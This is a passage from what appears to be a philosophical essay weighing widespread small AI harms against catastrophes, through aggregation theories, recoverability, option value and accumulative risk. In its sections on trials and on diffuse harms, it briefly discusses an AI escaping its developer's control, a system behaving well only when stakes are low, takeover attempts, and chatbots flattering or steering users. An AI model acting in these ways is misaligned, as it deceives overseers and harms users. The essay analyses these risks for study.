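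How much difference this makes depends on the size of the daily loss. Suppose, for illustration, that a claim counts against a death only if the person stands to lose at least a year of healthy life. A chatbot that wasted an hour of a user's day would take 24 years to waste a year of her life. One that wasted a minute a day would take 1,440 years, and sixty years of daily use would waste only about 15 days. Repetition can therefore make large daily losses relevant to a death, but a minute a day is too little.

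The same example shows why any sharp cutoff is awkward. After 23 years of losing an hour a day, the claims of 500 million users would count for nothing against one death. A year later they would all count, and would total 500 million years, equivalent to 12.5 million deaths at forty years lost per death. A defender could make the cutoff gradual, but with so many users the total would still rise enormously over a fairly short time.

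Considering the whole series of choices does help a limited aggregationist answer Parfit's argument about extra years and extra minutes. If she judged his million choices one at a time, she would have to give one person the extra year each time, and everyone would end up worse off. If she judges them together, each person has a claim to nearly two years from the minutes or one year from the alternative, so she can choose the minutes.

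### Which claim sets the standard?

Unlike the groups considered so far, real groups include people who face different harms. Very many users of a sycophantic chatbot lose a few minutes, for example, and some are in real danger. Tomlin argues that Voorhoeve's third step is ambiguous in such cases and that neither reading is acceptable.

In his examples, ten severe impairments outweigh a death, and ten mild ones outweigh a severe one. Mild impairments are relevant when weighed against severe ones, but not when weighed against deaths.

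Suppose a claim counts only if it is close enough in strength to the strongest claim in the situation. A lifeboat crew can rescue either 100 people facing mild impairment or ten facing severe impairment, and they rightly head for the 100. On the way, they learn that one of the 100 is dying. Compared with a death, the mild impairments are now too weak to count, and the ten severe impairments together outweigh the one death. The rule therefore implies that the crew should turn around and rescue the ten, even though they have learned only that someone in the larger group is in greater need than they thought.

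Suppose instead that we compare each claim only with the strongest claim on the other side. Group A contains one dying person, and group B contains ten people facing severe impairment. B wins very narrowly. We then add one person facing mild impairment to A and a billion such people to B. The person added to A counts, because the worst harm facing anyone in B is severe impairment, but the billion added to B do not, because someone in A faces death. Adding that one person can therefore change the decision from B to A, even though a billion people with the same claim were added to B.

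Tomlin tries two further rules and finds that they also fail. He suspects that no rule can satisfy two very plausible principles at once: equal claims should get equal weight, and adding a person to a group should never make the group less worth saving.

He also doubts that the procedure applies to most budgets. Suppose a hospital has $1 million, which could pay for either two life-saving operations at $500,000 each or a billion headache pills at a tenth of a cent each. The hospital could save either patient and still give a pill to any one person with a headache, so no two individual claims compete in Voorhoeve's sense, even though the money can't cover both operations and all the pills.

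One repair is to settle the strongest claim first, then the next strongest. In another of Tomlin's cases, a hospital with $1 million could save one life for $500,000, prevent severe impairments for $25,000 each, or prevent mild ones for $100 each. Following this procedure, it first compares the life with the 20 severe impairments it could prevent for the same money, and chooses to prevent the impairments. It then compares each remaining severe impairment with 250 mild ones, and chooses to prevent the mild ones. The hospital therefore spends its second $500,000 preventing 5,000 mild impairments instead of saving a life. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that no number of mild impairments should outweigh a life.

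### Adding people to both sides

Some defenders of limited aggregation respond to Tomlin by matching claims in turn, so that each claim need only be relevant to those it is matched with. Joe Horton argued in *Always Aggregate* (2018) that every form of limited aggregation must still accept one of two bad results. Hart restates the argument with hospital wards in *Limited aggregation's non-fatal non-dilemma* (2024). Four lost limbs exactly balance one death, and two lost fingers balance one lost limb. Lost fingers are relevant to lost limbs but not to deaths.

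A hospital can treat only one of two wards. Ward A has a dying patient and Ward B has a thousand patients who will each lose a finger, so the hospital chooses Ward A. Before treatment starts, a hundred patients who will each lose a limb arrive in Ward A, and five patients facing the same injury arrive in Ward B. Some limited views match the five limbs in Ward B against the death in Ward A, and conclude that the limbs outweigh the death. They then match the thousand fingers in Ward B against the hundred limbs in Ward A, and conclude that the fingers outweigh the limbs. So the hospital switches to Ward B, although Ward A gained twenty times as many new patients as Ward B, all facing the same injury. Hart agrees with Horton that no view with this result is acceptable.

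Avoiding the absurd switch to Ward B leads to the other result. Suppose the hospital faces two separate choices. It can save one patient from death or five from losing a limb, and it can save a hundred patients from paraplegia or a thousand from losing a finger. By Hart's numbers, it should save the limbs and the fingers. Now suppose administrators merge the wards, so that the hospital must save either the dying patient and the hundred facing paraplegia, or everyone at risk of losing a limb or a finger. On a view that avoids the switch, the hospital must now save the dying patient and the hundred, even though it should save neither group when the choices are separate.

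Hart replies that every limited view has this feature, so it gives no reason to accept the absurd switch as well. He shows this by pairing the same groups differently. The dying patient takes priority over the thousand lost fingers, because they are irrelevant to a death, and a hundred cases of paraplegia outweigh five lost limbs. The dying patient and the hundred now win both separate choices. Whichever side the hospital saves after the merger, some way of dividing the patients would have made that side lose. Steuwer makes the same point with his own example.

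Limited aggregation cannot avoid this result, but an aggregationist could take that as a reason to reject the whole approach. So Hart also explains why merging might matter. A football team can lose even if each of its players is better than his counterpart, because players affect one another's performance. Claims affect one another too, since whether a lost finger counts depends on what else is at stake. Hart proposes matching each claim with the relevant opposing claims closest to it in strength. After the merger, the hospital can match the five limbs with cases of paraplegia instead of with the death. Nothing then outweighs the death, and the fingers are irrelevant to it. If the five patients ask why they will lose their limbs, the hospital can point to others who faced something at least as bad.

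Horton anticipated this kind of reply and tried to make it look ridiculous. He imagined a rescuer with a pair of buttons on each side of her, who may press one button in each pair. If her arms are long enough to press a button on each side at once, she seems to face a single combined choice, but if they are slightly too short, she faces two separate choices, and different people die. Hart answers that the timing is irrelevant, and that the choices are separate if pressing a button on one side leaves both buttons on the other side available, and combined if it does not.

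Developers sometimes make separate choices about harms and sometimes a single choice that combines them. A company might choose which of two faults to fix in its chatbot and, separately, which of two to fix in its coding agent. Or it might have to release one of two finished systems, each with its own set of faults. Hart's view could rank the same harms differently in these two situations, so a company that followed it would have to be careful about what it bundled together.

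### A veto for the person with most to lose

Steuwer keeps the matching of claims but lets a person with a strong claim veto any kind of claim that is irrelevant to hers, if counting claims of that kind would lead to her not being saved. Steuwer's reason is that we owe a respectful explanation to anyone we fail to save, and it is disrespectful to let someone die for the sake of people whose claims are irrelevant to hers.

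This deals with most of the cases above. In Tomlin's lifeboat example, the dying person has no reason to veto the claims of the people around her who face mild impairment, because those claims support her own side, so the crew stays on course. Where a billion people on the other side face mild impairment, the dying person does veto their claims. But the veto covers every claim of that kind, including the one on her own side, so equal claims still get equal weight. The dying patient in Ward A can veto the claims based on the thousand lost fingers, so the hospital does not switch wards.

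The veto also has the odd effect that adding the same claim to both sides can change which side wins. In one of Steuwer's cases, one person facing severe impairment and eleven facing mild impairment win against eleven people facing moderate impairment. If we add one person facing severe impairment to each side, the side with the moderate claims wins, because the person added to it can veto the mild claims. Steuwer accepts this and says the new person changes what we could justify to those we leave behind. Hart maintains that Steuwer's view still leads to a version of the absurd switch between wards.

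Philosophers have found versions of limited aggregation that escape the worst examples, but these versions are complicated and their inventors disagree about which is right. *The Relevance View* (Mann 2020) defended limited aggregation after Tomlin's critique, and Mann (2026) develops it further. Tomlin himself accepted the view until he thought of his counterexamples. He now sees a choice between full aggregation, with its conclusion about headaches, and some better form of limited aggregation. This seems fair, because the counterexamples are strong evidence against particular rules for mixed groups but much weaker evidence against the original judgment about Jones and the football viewers.

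### Flattery and catastrophe

If that judgment is right, preventing minor flattery cannot justify accepting a catastrophe, however widespread the flattery is. Suppose a developer could either make a chatbot's praise more honest or prevent an accident that would kill a thousand people. It should prevent the accident, whether the chatbot has a million users or a billion. Even if early releases do enormous harm in total because so many people use them, that harm would not outweigh a catastrophe as long as each user loses very little.

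But the same reasoning limits what developers can say in their own favor. If no number of wasted minutes can outweigh a death, then no number of saved minutes can either. A company that knew a release would kill people could not defend it by pointing to the small conveniences it gave hundreds of millions of others. Companies usually face only a risk of deaths, though, and limited aggregationists disagree about how much a person's claim weakens when she is only at risk.

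The view also gives no reason to ignore a sycophantic chatbot's gravest effects. If a user dies because of the chatbot's encouragement, that user's claim counts in full, even if the other users lost only time.

Minor flattery can still be worth fixing. When no one has a graver claim, the users' claims are the strongest, and their number matters. A developer who must choose between fixing a fault that wastes an hour for each of 500 million users and one that wastes an hour for each of a million should fix the more widespread one. Lazar's version of the view lets us pursue the greatest total well-being once we have satisfied people's claims as well as we can. Limited aggregation is also only a view about whom to help, so a company that made its chatbot flatter people to keep them using it might still wrong them by manipulating them, however little each of them lost.

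It is less clear when a graver harm does compete with a small one. A large company could nearly always move one more engineer from correcting flattery to preventing disasters. If that is enough for the two to compete, the company should never correct minor flattery, which is as implausible as the similar result for thresholds. If they compete only when the company cannot do both, as Voorhoeve's definition suggests, it is often permitted to fix the flattery. Tomlin's example of hospital budgets shows that defenders of the view still need to say where a company's duty lies between these extremes.

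## The case for judging failures by whether they can be undone

Full aggregation and limited aggregation both rank failures by how badly they harm people, but differ in how they add up harms to different people. The third position judges failures by whether people can stop and repair the harm afterward. On this view, a large harm may be safer to risk than a smaller one if people could undo the large harm but not the smaller one.

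OpenAI uses this position to defend early release, while Eliezer Yudkowsky uses it to argue that nobody should try to build superintelligent AI with present methods.

### Two camps with one standard

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI sorts AI failures into misuse by people, misaligned behavior by AI systems, and disruption of society. Each kind can range from harm to one person, through "painful setbacks for humanity", to "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". Learning from use makes sense for the failures that can be recovered from. If a model's risks became unacceptable, OpenAI says it might test the model only in secure settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed but not the model itself. It also wants developers to consider, before publishing a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), how malicious people could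 modify the model. Once other people have downloaded the weights, a company cannot recall those copies, though it can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers.

Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of this statement but objected to its history of GPT-2. OpenAI had traced its caution over GPT-2 to an old belief that AGI would arrive suddenly. Brundage, who helped plan the release, said this belief had played no role. OpenAI released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one, an approach he considered entirely consistent with iterative deployment. If he is right, GPT-2 was an early success of iterative deployment, and OpenAI was wrong to present it as the mistake that the policy corrected.

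Brundage was more worried about the burden of proof. He thought the statement made concerns look alarmist and implied that only "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" would justify acting on them. OpenAI says elsewhere in the statement that the best time to act is before a risk fully materializes, so his complaint is partly about emphasis. But the emphasis matters if some harms are unrecoverable, because evidence about those harms has to come before release, while evidence about recoverable harms is still useful afterward.

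In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks OpenAI was right to release GPT-2 in stages, even though the feared misuse never came, because this let the company test its fears while it could still turn the model off. He supports iterative deployment for now, provided that developers use it partly "to figure out when to stop".

*Resources for Chapter 10*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the problem as getting useful work from an artificial superintelligence (ASI) reliably and without a catastrophe. Yudkowsky doubts that people will solve this problem in time. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), he argues that humanity gets one attempt, because a bad enough failure would leave nobody to make another.

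He does not deny that developers can learn from weaker systems, but he argues that a theory of how to survive an AI system that could kill everyone has to come entirely from experiments on systems that could not. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion, since a thief who thinks ahead would return the ten.

Yudkowsky also thinks that a project can be unrecoverable even if most of its steps are recoverable. French soldiers could lose a skirmish in 1940 and learn from it. But once Germany had conquered France, the French could not go back to 1929 and extend the Maginot Line, their chain of border forts, to cover the forest the Germans came through. Similarly, a developer might correct a thousand chatbot faults and then meet one failure that it could not correct.

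Some alignment researchers think Yudkowsky gives too little weight to what developers can learn from earlier failures. A comment on *Irretrievability* quotes Paul Christiano's complaint that Yudkowsky often confuses having to succeed on the first critical try with being unable to learn anything useful before it. Christiano expects developers to learn a lot from experiments and trial and error. Another commenter called this a quantitative disagreement about how much of what developers learn from weak systems carries over to dangerous ones, and said the post gives no way to measure it.

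This seems right, and it amounts to a dispute about the size of $p_0 - p_1$ in the earlier inequality for early release. The book's thesis also depends on other unsettled facts. A review in Lawfare lists how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman one. For example, if the first such system tried to take over and failed, people would get another attempt.

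### Three levels of recovery

People can undo a failure in one respect while it remains permanent in another, so it helps to separate three levels of recovery:

- **System recovery:** developers change or withdraw the AI system, so that the fault stops causing harm.
- **Personal recovery:** the people harmed get back what they lost, or something that makes up for it.
- **Societal recovery:** society keeps its ability to notice errors and correct them.

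| Failure | System recovery | Personal recovery | Societal recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot wastes a few minutes of each user's time | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| A chatbot's advice leads to a user's death | Yes | No | Yes |
| A developer publishes the weights of a harmful model | Not for every copy | Depends on the harm | Probably |
| AI systems permanently take control from humans | No | No | No |

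When a developer announces that it has fixed a fault, it is normally claiming only that the system has recovered. Even that claim needs checking against what happened after real failures.

Writers on existential risk give special weight to a society's ability to recover. A society that lost this ability could no longer fix its AI systems or compensate anyone they harmed, so every later failure might be permanent too. Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, observes that humans formed their attitudes to risk by trial and error as they dealt with wars, droughts and epidemics, which have happened many times. Trial and error requires survivors, so Grey and Segerie, drawing on Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord, call for preventing existential catastrophes rather than reacting to them.

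A thought experiment by Parfit, quoted in Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), shows how much it could matter whether a failure can be undone. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war, but Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger. With eight billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion, and the second would kill only 80 million more. But those 80 million could have rebuilt civilization, and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people lived on it at any one time, there would be about $10^{16}$ future lives of normal length.

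This version of the argument still depends on a sum. Bostrom assumes that the value of lives adds up and that future lives count as much as present ones. He infers that cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives, since

$$10^{-8} \times 10^{16} = 10^8$$

Anyone who denies that a billion headaches can outweigh a death is unlikely to be persuaded by an argument that multiplies a tiny probability by $10^{16}$ people who may never exist. If that were the whole argument, recoverability would be just one more factor in the aggregationist's calculation.

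Bostrom also makes an argument that doesn't depend on such a total. We may be badly mistaken about what is valuable, so we have reason to preserve our ability to recognize value and steer toward it. A society that keeps this ability can later discover that it was wrong about, say, whether enough wasted minutes can be as bad as a death. Full and limited aggregationists therefore share a reason to protect society's ability to recover, even though each group expects the other to turn out to be wrong.

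Even without mass death, a society can fail to recover. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes futures in which humanity survives but never develops much further, perhaps because a stable global regime blocks change. It also includes futures that go badly wrong in ways nobody can later fix.

### What the ability to stop is worth

In the 1970s, economists worked out the value of keeping a choice open. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974) studied choices like whether to develop wild land. An owner who preserves the land can still build on it next year, but cannot restore the wilderness after building. If the owner expects to learn more about the land's value, waiting has an advantage that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits misses.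 An OECD text on cost-benefit analysis calls this advantage quasi-option value and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when the future is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and there is something to learn, but it does not require the owner to dislike risk.

In an invented example, an AI system would run for ten periods. With probability 0.9 it is sound and yields a benefit of 10 in each period. With probability 0.1 it is harmful and causes a loss of 50 in each period. The developer learns which during the first period, either by releasing the system or by holding it back for that period and testing it.

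| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now, able to stop after one period | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 | 85 |
| Wait one period, then release only if sound | 0.9 × 90 | 81 |
| Release now, unable to stop | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 | 40 |

So the developer should release immediately if it can stop the system, and otherwise wait, even though the system and the odds are the same in both cases.

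If the developer waited one period, learned nothing and then released the system irreversibly, it could expect nine periods worth 4 each, or 36. Learning the truth raises this to 81, so the quasi-option value is 45. Waiting gives up the 4 expected from the first period, so it beats an immediate irreversible release by 41.

The example also gives a definite form to Brundage's point about the burden of proof. If $p$ is the chance that the system is harmful, an immediate release that the developer can stop beats waiting when

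$$100(1-p) - 50p > 90(1-p)$$

This holds when $p$ is less than one in six. If the developer cannot stop the system, the loss rises from 50 to 500, and $p$ has to be less than one in 51. A developer who applied the one-in-six limit to an irreversible release could accept a $p$ as much as eight and a half times the correct limit.

Immediate release also requires high confidence that the developer can stop a harmful system. If the developer's means of stopping it work only with probability $q$, immediate release is worth $40 + 45q$, which exceeds the 81 from waiting only if $q$ is above about 91 percent. Each extra period in which a harmful system keeps running lowers the value of release by 5. If the developer takes two periods to notice the harm and stop it, release is worth 80, and waiting was the better choice.

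An error can also disable the means of correcting it. Yudkowsky's example is Viking 1, a NASA lander that engineers had designed to receive software updates on Mars. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its aging battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further updates, and NASA never regained contact.

### If only release can reveal the truth

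The example assumes that a developer can learn as much by waiting as by releasing. OpenAI denies this because it does not think theory and laboratory tests can reveal every problem. If OpenAI is right and the developer learns nothing by waiting, then waiting only postpones the benefits. The developer is left to choose between releasing the system and never releasing it, which is worth zero.

The developer should then make a release it can stop unless $p$ exceeds two thirds. Even a release it cannot stop is worth 40, so on these numbers the developer should go ahead with that too. This is the best case for early release, but it depends heavily on the size of the loss. If the harmful system caused a total loss of 5,000 instead of 500, a release the developer cannot stop would be worth −410, and the developer should not make it. An existential catastrophe would be a far larger loss than 5,000.

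Developers can often release a system to a few people first. Suppose a trial with one percent of users brings one percent of the usual gains and losses, and reveals in one period whether the system is sound. The trial itself is worth 0.04, and the chance to release a sound system afterward is worth 81. Together they are worth nearly as much as a full release that the developer can stop, and twice as much as a full release that the developer can't stop.

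Small trials work least well for some of the harms that matter most. A fault that kills one user in a million would probably not show up among a few thousand testers. An AI system able to escape its developer's control might do so during the trial, no matter how few testers there were. If Yudkowsky is right, a system may also behave well in a trial because so little is at stake there.

Waiting also causes permanent harm. If an AI system would have improved medical care, some patients will die during the delay. The developer can still release the system later, but that will not help those patients. Later economists also found that uncertainty and irreversibility do not always favor holding back when the choice is how much to invest rather than whether to invest.

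Withdrawing a product also does not undo everything its release caused. Mowshowitz argues that the launch of ChatGPT mattered mainly because it set off a huge increase in interest in AI and spending on it. If OpenAI had taken the chatbot offline a month later, its competitors would still have remembered what they had seen.

### Permanent losses and survivable disasters

Repairing a system does not undo the harm it has already done to people, though diffuse harms can look reversible because developers can patch the systems that cause them. In the earlier example, a fault gives each of 500 million users a one-in-a-million chance of dying. Even if the company repaired the fault within a day of noticing it and society went on as before, about 500 people would still be dead. It would therefore be a mistake to rank this failure as mild because the system recovered.

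Society often survives concentrated disasters. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed 50 to 100 million people, according to Grey and Segerie, and Bostrom points out that it hardly shows on a graph of world population. He thinks that even if a nuclear war destroyed global civilization, one might expect people to rebuild it eventually. But societal recovery can't be the only thing that matters, because then an AI accident that killed 50 million people would count as fairly minor, which is absurd.

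Bostrom takes a weaker position. His rule, which he calls maxipok, is to maximize the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe, but he offers it as a rule of thumb and says there are other moral ends. A developer who treated it as absolute could hardly ever justify fixing an ordinary fault, which is the same problem that Dorsey's threshold creates.

Some permanent losses are small. Bostrom's grid of risks includes the loss of one Picasso painting and of one species of beetle. A month-long epidemic from which everyone fully recovered could easily be worse than either. In a strict sense nearly every harm is permanent, since nobody gets back a wasted hour. Permanence makes a harm much worse when the loss keeps growing or closes off important choices.

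These cases suggest that recoverability should correct a sum of harms but cannot replace one. An aggregationist might ask why it needs separate attention, since a complete sum would already include future losses and lost choices. One answer is that estimates are least reliable where errors do the most harm. Bostrom, citing work by Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, notes that when an analysis finds a disaster very improbable, most of the remaining risk may come from the chance that the analysis is wrong. Suppose a safety review puts the chance of a permanent disaster at one in a million. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the review is badly flawed, and the disaster has a one percent chance in that case, the overall risk is about 11 in a million. A developer who underestimates a recoverable harm will see the damage and revise the estimate, but may never get that chance if the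 harm is unrecoverable. This is a good reason to demand a margin of safety for irreversible steps even when the expected harm looks small.

### When correcting errors is enough

In *Low-stakes alignment*, Christiano (2021) defines more exactly when developers can safely rely on correcting errors as they appear. He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions. We care only about its average behavior over periods much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. This excludes situations where an AI system could quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from humans.

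When no single decision matters much, developers don't have to anticipate every difficult case. If people start using a chatbot in a new way, it may perform badly for a while, but the developers can train it on the new cases and it will adapt. Its mistakes in the meantime will do little harm in total.

Let $T$ be the number of decisions the AI system makes, and let $\rho$ be the most that any one decision can matter, assuming the system decides well from then on. Let $k$ be the delay before retraining takes account of a decision, measured in further decisions. The product $\rho k$ is then the most damage that the system can do before developers correct it. Christiano's goal is to keep the total shortfall, compared with a system that always tries to do what people want, within a constant multiple of

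$$\rho k \sqrt{T}$$

If the number of decisions rises a hundredfold, this limit rises only tenfold, so the permitted shortfall per decision falls by 90 percent. But the limit is useful only if $\rho k$ is small compared with everything at stake. If a single decision could cause human extinction, $\rho$ would be too large for the limit to guarantee anything.

Mathematicians have proved limits of this kind for a simple class of training problems, which does not include neural networks. Christiano expects similar limits to hold for neural networks, and said in 2021 that the experiments he knew of broadly fit that expectation.

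A sycophantic chatbot comes close to meeting the low-stakes condition for most users, because no single flattering reply matters much, but one reply could be decisive for someone considering suicide. Christiano measures stakes against the total value at risk, and by that measure one death is small compared with the welfare of half a billion people. A limited aggregationist could object that this comparison hides the claim of the person who dies, which should count in full. Defining low stakes precisely therefore does not avoid the dispute about adding up harms.

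Christiano's argument also assumes that developers can recognize errors. He begins by supposing that they have a perfect measure of how good each decision was, then concedes that no such measure exists, partly because a decision's consequences may take years to appear. If developers judged a chatbot by its users' ratings, and users rated flattery highly, each round of retraining would make the chatbot flatter them more. Christiano warns that even when every decision is low-stakes, a situation can deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that humans do not understand. Developers might then correct their AI systems constantly without being able to tell whether the corrections were improvements.

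## The case that small harms can accumulate into a catastrophe

Christiano's worry about slow deterioration points toward the fourth position, that small harms can accumulate into a catastrophe. On this view, it is a mistake to treat widespread small harms and catastrophes as alternatives, because the small harms may help cause the catastrophe they are weighed against. In the inequality for early release, a large enough total of early harm, $n \times h$, could then raise $p_1$, the chance of catastrophe after early release.

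### Sudden and gradual routes

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a decisive hypothesis with an accumulative one. The decisive hypothesis is that an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources, ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The accumulative hypothesis is that a series of less severe disruptions weakens society until a triggering event, which may be fairly modest, causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

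Her illustration is set in 2040. Years of deepfakes, hacked household devices, surveillance and automation have left many people out of work and unsure what to believe. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents, a blackout that a healthier society might have got through. Markets crash, people cannot organize a response because they trust no common source of news, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

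In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a decline that no single event has to set off. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because they need people to run them. Workers have received about 60 percent of US national income for over a century, and even a dictator needs human police who will obey. If AI systems take over these roles, institutions lose a strong reason to look after people, and could drift away from human interests even while each AI system does what its owner asked. In the worst case, people would no longer be able to influence events or even get what they need to live.

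In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2025) breaks his version of the argument into three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, these will interact so that the whole is much worse than the sum, and the result will be an existential catastrophe. He starts from a world in which no single actor dominates, people can keep up with the pace of change, and no AI agent has limitless ambitions, so his route to catastrophe does not begin with the kind of system Yudkowsky fears. He claims only that this route is plausible enough to deserve study.

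In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), the computer scientists Li, Jiang and Liu focus more on ordinary chatbots. They define trajectory neglect as underestimating harms that depend on how a system is used over time, because assessors concentrate on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. A developer makes this error if it samples a chatbot's replies, finds none unacceptable, and concludes that the chatbot is safe for years of daily use.

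Each of these accounts has to explain why small harms would do more damage in combination than the sum of what they do separately. The accounts give four reasons, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### Repetition in one user

Li and colleagues imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Every reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, so a reviewer who read only one would find nothing wrong with it. Over many sessions, the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts and keeps supplying them, and the user finds it harder to consider any others.

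If a thousand replies each waste a minute, together they waste a thousand minutes. But if earlier replies make later ones more harmful, the total harm is greater than the replies would cause separately. For example, a claim can seem more credible after a user has heard it often, and a user who has come to trust an assistant may be easier to persuade. Details that a user disclosed for separate tasks reveal more about them in combination. Each answer may also partly shape the user's next question. Li and colleagues suspect that this feedback is stronger with chatbots than with social media, since a feed mostly selects from existing posts, while a chatbot can write a new argument to meet the user's latest objection.

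Suppose each week of flattery shifts a user's judgment by one unit. If the shifts add up, the total after a year is 52. If a tenth of the accumulated shift fades each week, because she talks to friends or finds out that she was wrong, the total never passes 10. If the accumulated shift instead grows by a tenth each week, the total is about 1,400. But after four weeks the three totals are 4, 3.4 and 4.6, which a study could easily fail to tell apart. The longest chatbot experiment that Li and colleagues cite ran for four weeks.

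### Errors that many people share

When many organizations rely on the same AI model, they tend to make the same mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 finding that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organization using it and still leave society worse off than separate, noisier evaluators would.

When employers share the same errors, the total harm can grow even if the number of errors doesn't. Suppose a million qualified applicants each apply to ten employers, and every employer wrongly rejects a tenth of them, for a total of a million wrongful rejections. If the employers' errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same person is one in ten billion, so almost everyone gets an offer. If all ten use one model that makes the same errors each time, there are still a million wrongful rejections, but 100,000 people get no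 offer at all. The total harm is greater because an applicant needs only one job, so being rejected by all ten employers is much more than ten times as bad as being rejected by one.

Shared errors also make second opinions less useful. In the simulated markets of *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), AI agents bet on the answers to questions. Ten agents running on the same model were right 67.6 percent of the time, while a single agent working alone managed 70.2 percent. The correlation between the errors of two such agents was about 0.68. A standard formula converts a correlation $r$ among $N$ forecasters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

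$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)r}$$

For ten agents, this gives about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding more agents would hardly help, since the result never exceeds $1/r$, or about 1.5. The correlation across different model families was 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

Buying from several companies may help even less than that. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, which could distort these figures, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Shared error is still the best measured of the four mechanisms, but neither study tested whether people who consult these models make the same mistakes in important decisions, which a catastrophe would also require.

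### Harms that make one another worse

Different harms can also interact. Bales argues mainly that some harms weaken society's capacity to deal with all the others, rather than relying on links between specific pairs of harms. One such link is that cyberattacks might spread the knowledge needed to build weapons.

He describes four ways this could happen. Unemployment and inequality could breed unrest and weaken governments. A stream of AI accidents and attacks could use up money, staff and attention, as Covid did in British hospitals. Wealthy people could protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, and so have less reason to fix the damage. And disinformation could stop the public from agreeing on what the problem is.

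In each case, the total harm is greater than the sum of the separate harms because a harm that people could normally contain does more damage when they are already struggling. Harms may also reinforce one another. Disinformation might damage the economy, and people who lost their jobs might then be more likely to believe disinformation. If each round of this loop did half as much harm as the one before, the total would be twice the original harm. If each round did nine-tenths as much, the total would be ten times the original, and if the rounds never weakened, it would grow without limit.

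Diffuse harms could also contribute to a sudden catastrophe. Bales thinks an attempted AI takeover would be more likely to succeed in a society that had already handed much of its decision-making to AI systems and could no longer coordinate. A developer who ignored diffuse harms to concentrate on preventing takeover might therefore make takeover more likely.

### Losing the judgment to notice

People usually limit the harm from a fault by noticing it. In Christiano's analysis, the most damage a system could do before correction is $\rho k$, where $k$ is the delay before retraining takes account of a decision. If people become worse at recognizing errors, $k$ rises for every fault, including those unrelated to what impaired their judgment. Doubling $k$ doubles the maximum damage from each fault.

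Kulveit and colleagues suggest several ways people could lose this ability. Workers and firms may stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, well before AI can replace them. Laws drafted by AI systems might become too complicated for citizens to criticize. An economy could also grow quickly while people lost control of it, so the usual signs of trouble would be missing.

Attempts to fix the problem may move it elsewhere. Government support for people who have lost their jobs protects their incomes, but it makes them dependent on a state that relies less on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to governments that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. The analogy is reasonable, but their claim that societies lose the ability to correct course is based on argument rather than measurement.

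### A threshold model

A simple invented model shows how harm could look steady for years and then stop being steady. Suppose AI faults do 10 units of harm each year. They also use up one unit of slack, meaning society's spare capacity to absorb trouble, and society begins with 12 units. While any slack remains, the harm stays at 10 a year. Once it is gone, problems that people would once have contained begin to cause others, and the harm doubles every year. For a year $t$ after the twelfth, the total harm so far is

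$$120 + 10\,(2^{\,t-11} - 2)$$

| Year | Total harm if there is no threshold | Total harm if slack runs out after year 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 50 |
| 12 | 120 | 120 |
| 14 | 140 | 180 |
| 16 | 160 | 420 |
| 20 | 200 | 5,220 |

Kasirzadeh's triggering event is easy to include here. A blackout that uses up three units of slack at the end of year 2 only brings the threshold forward by three years. The same blackout at the end of year 10 uses up all the remaining slack at once.

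The two columns are identical for the first twelve years, so even perfect data on harm could not distinguish them during that time. A run of steady years is only weak evidence against a threshold. Suppose someone initially gives the threshold a 20 percent chance and thinks the doubling is equally likely to begin in any of the first 20 years. She should still give the threshold about a 16 percent chance after five steady years and about 9 percent after twelve.

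Early data could even be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise as automation begins but collapse before it is complete.

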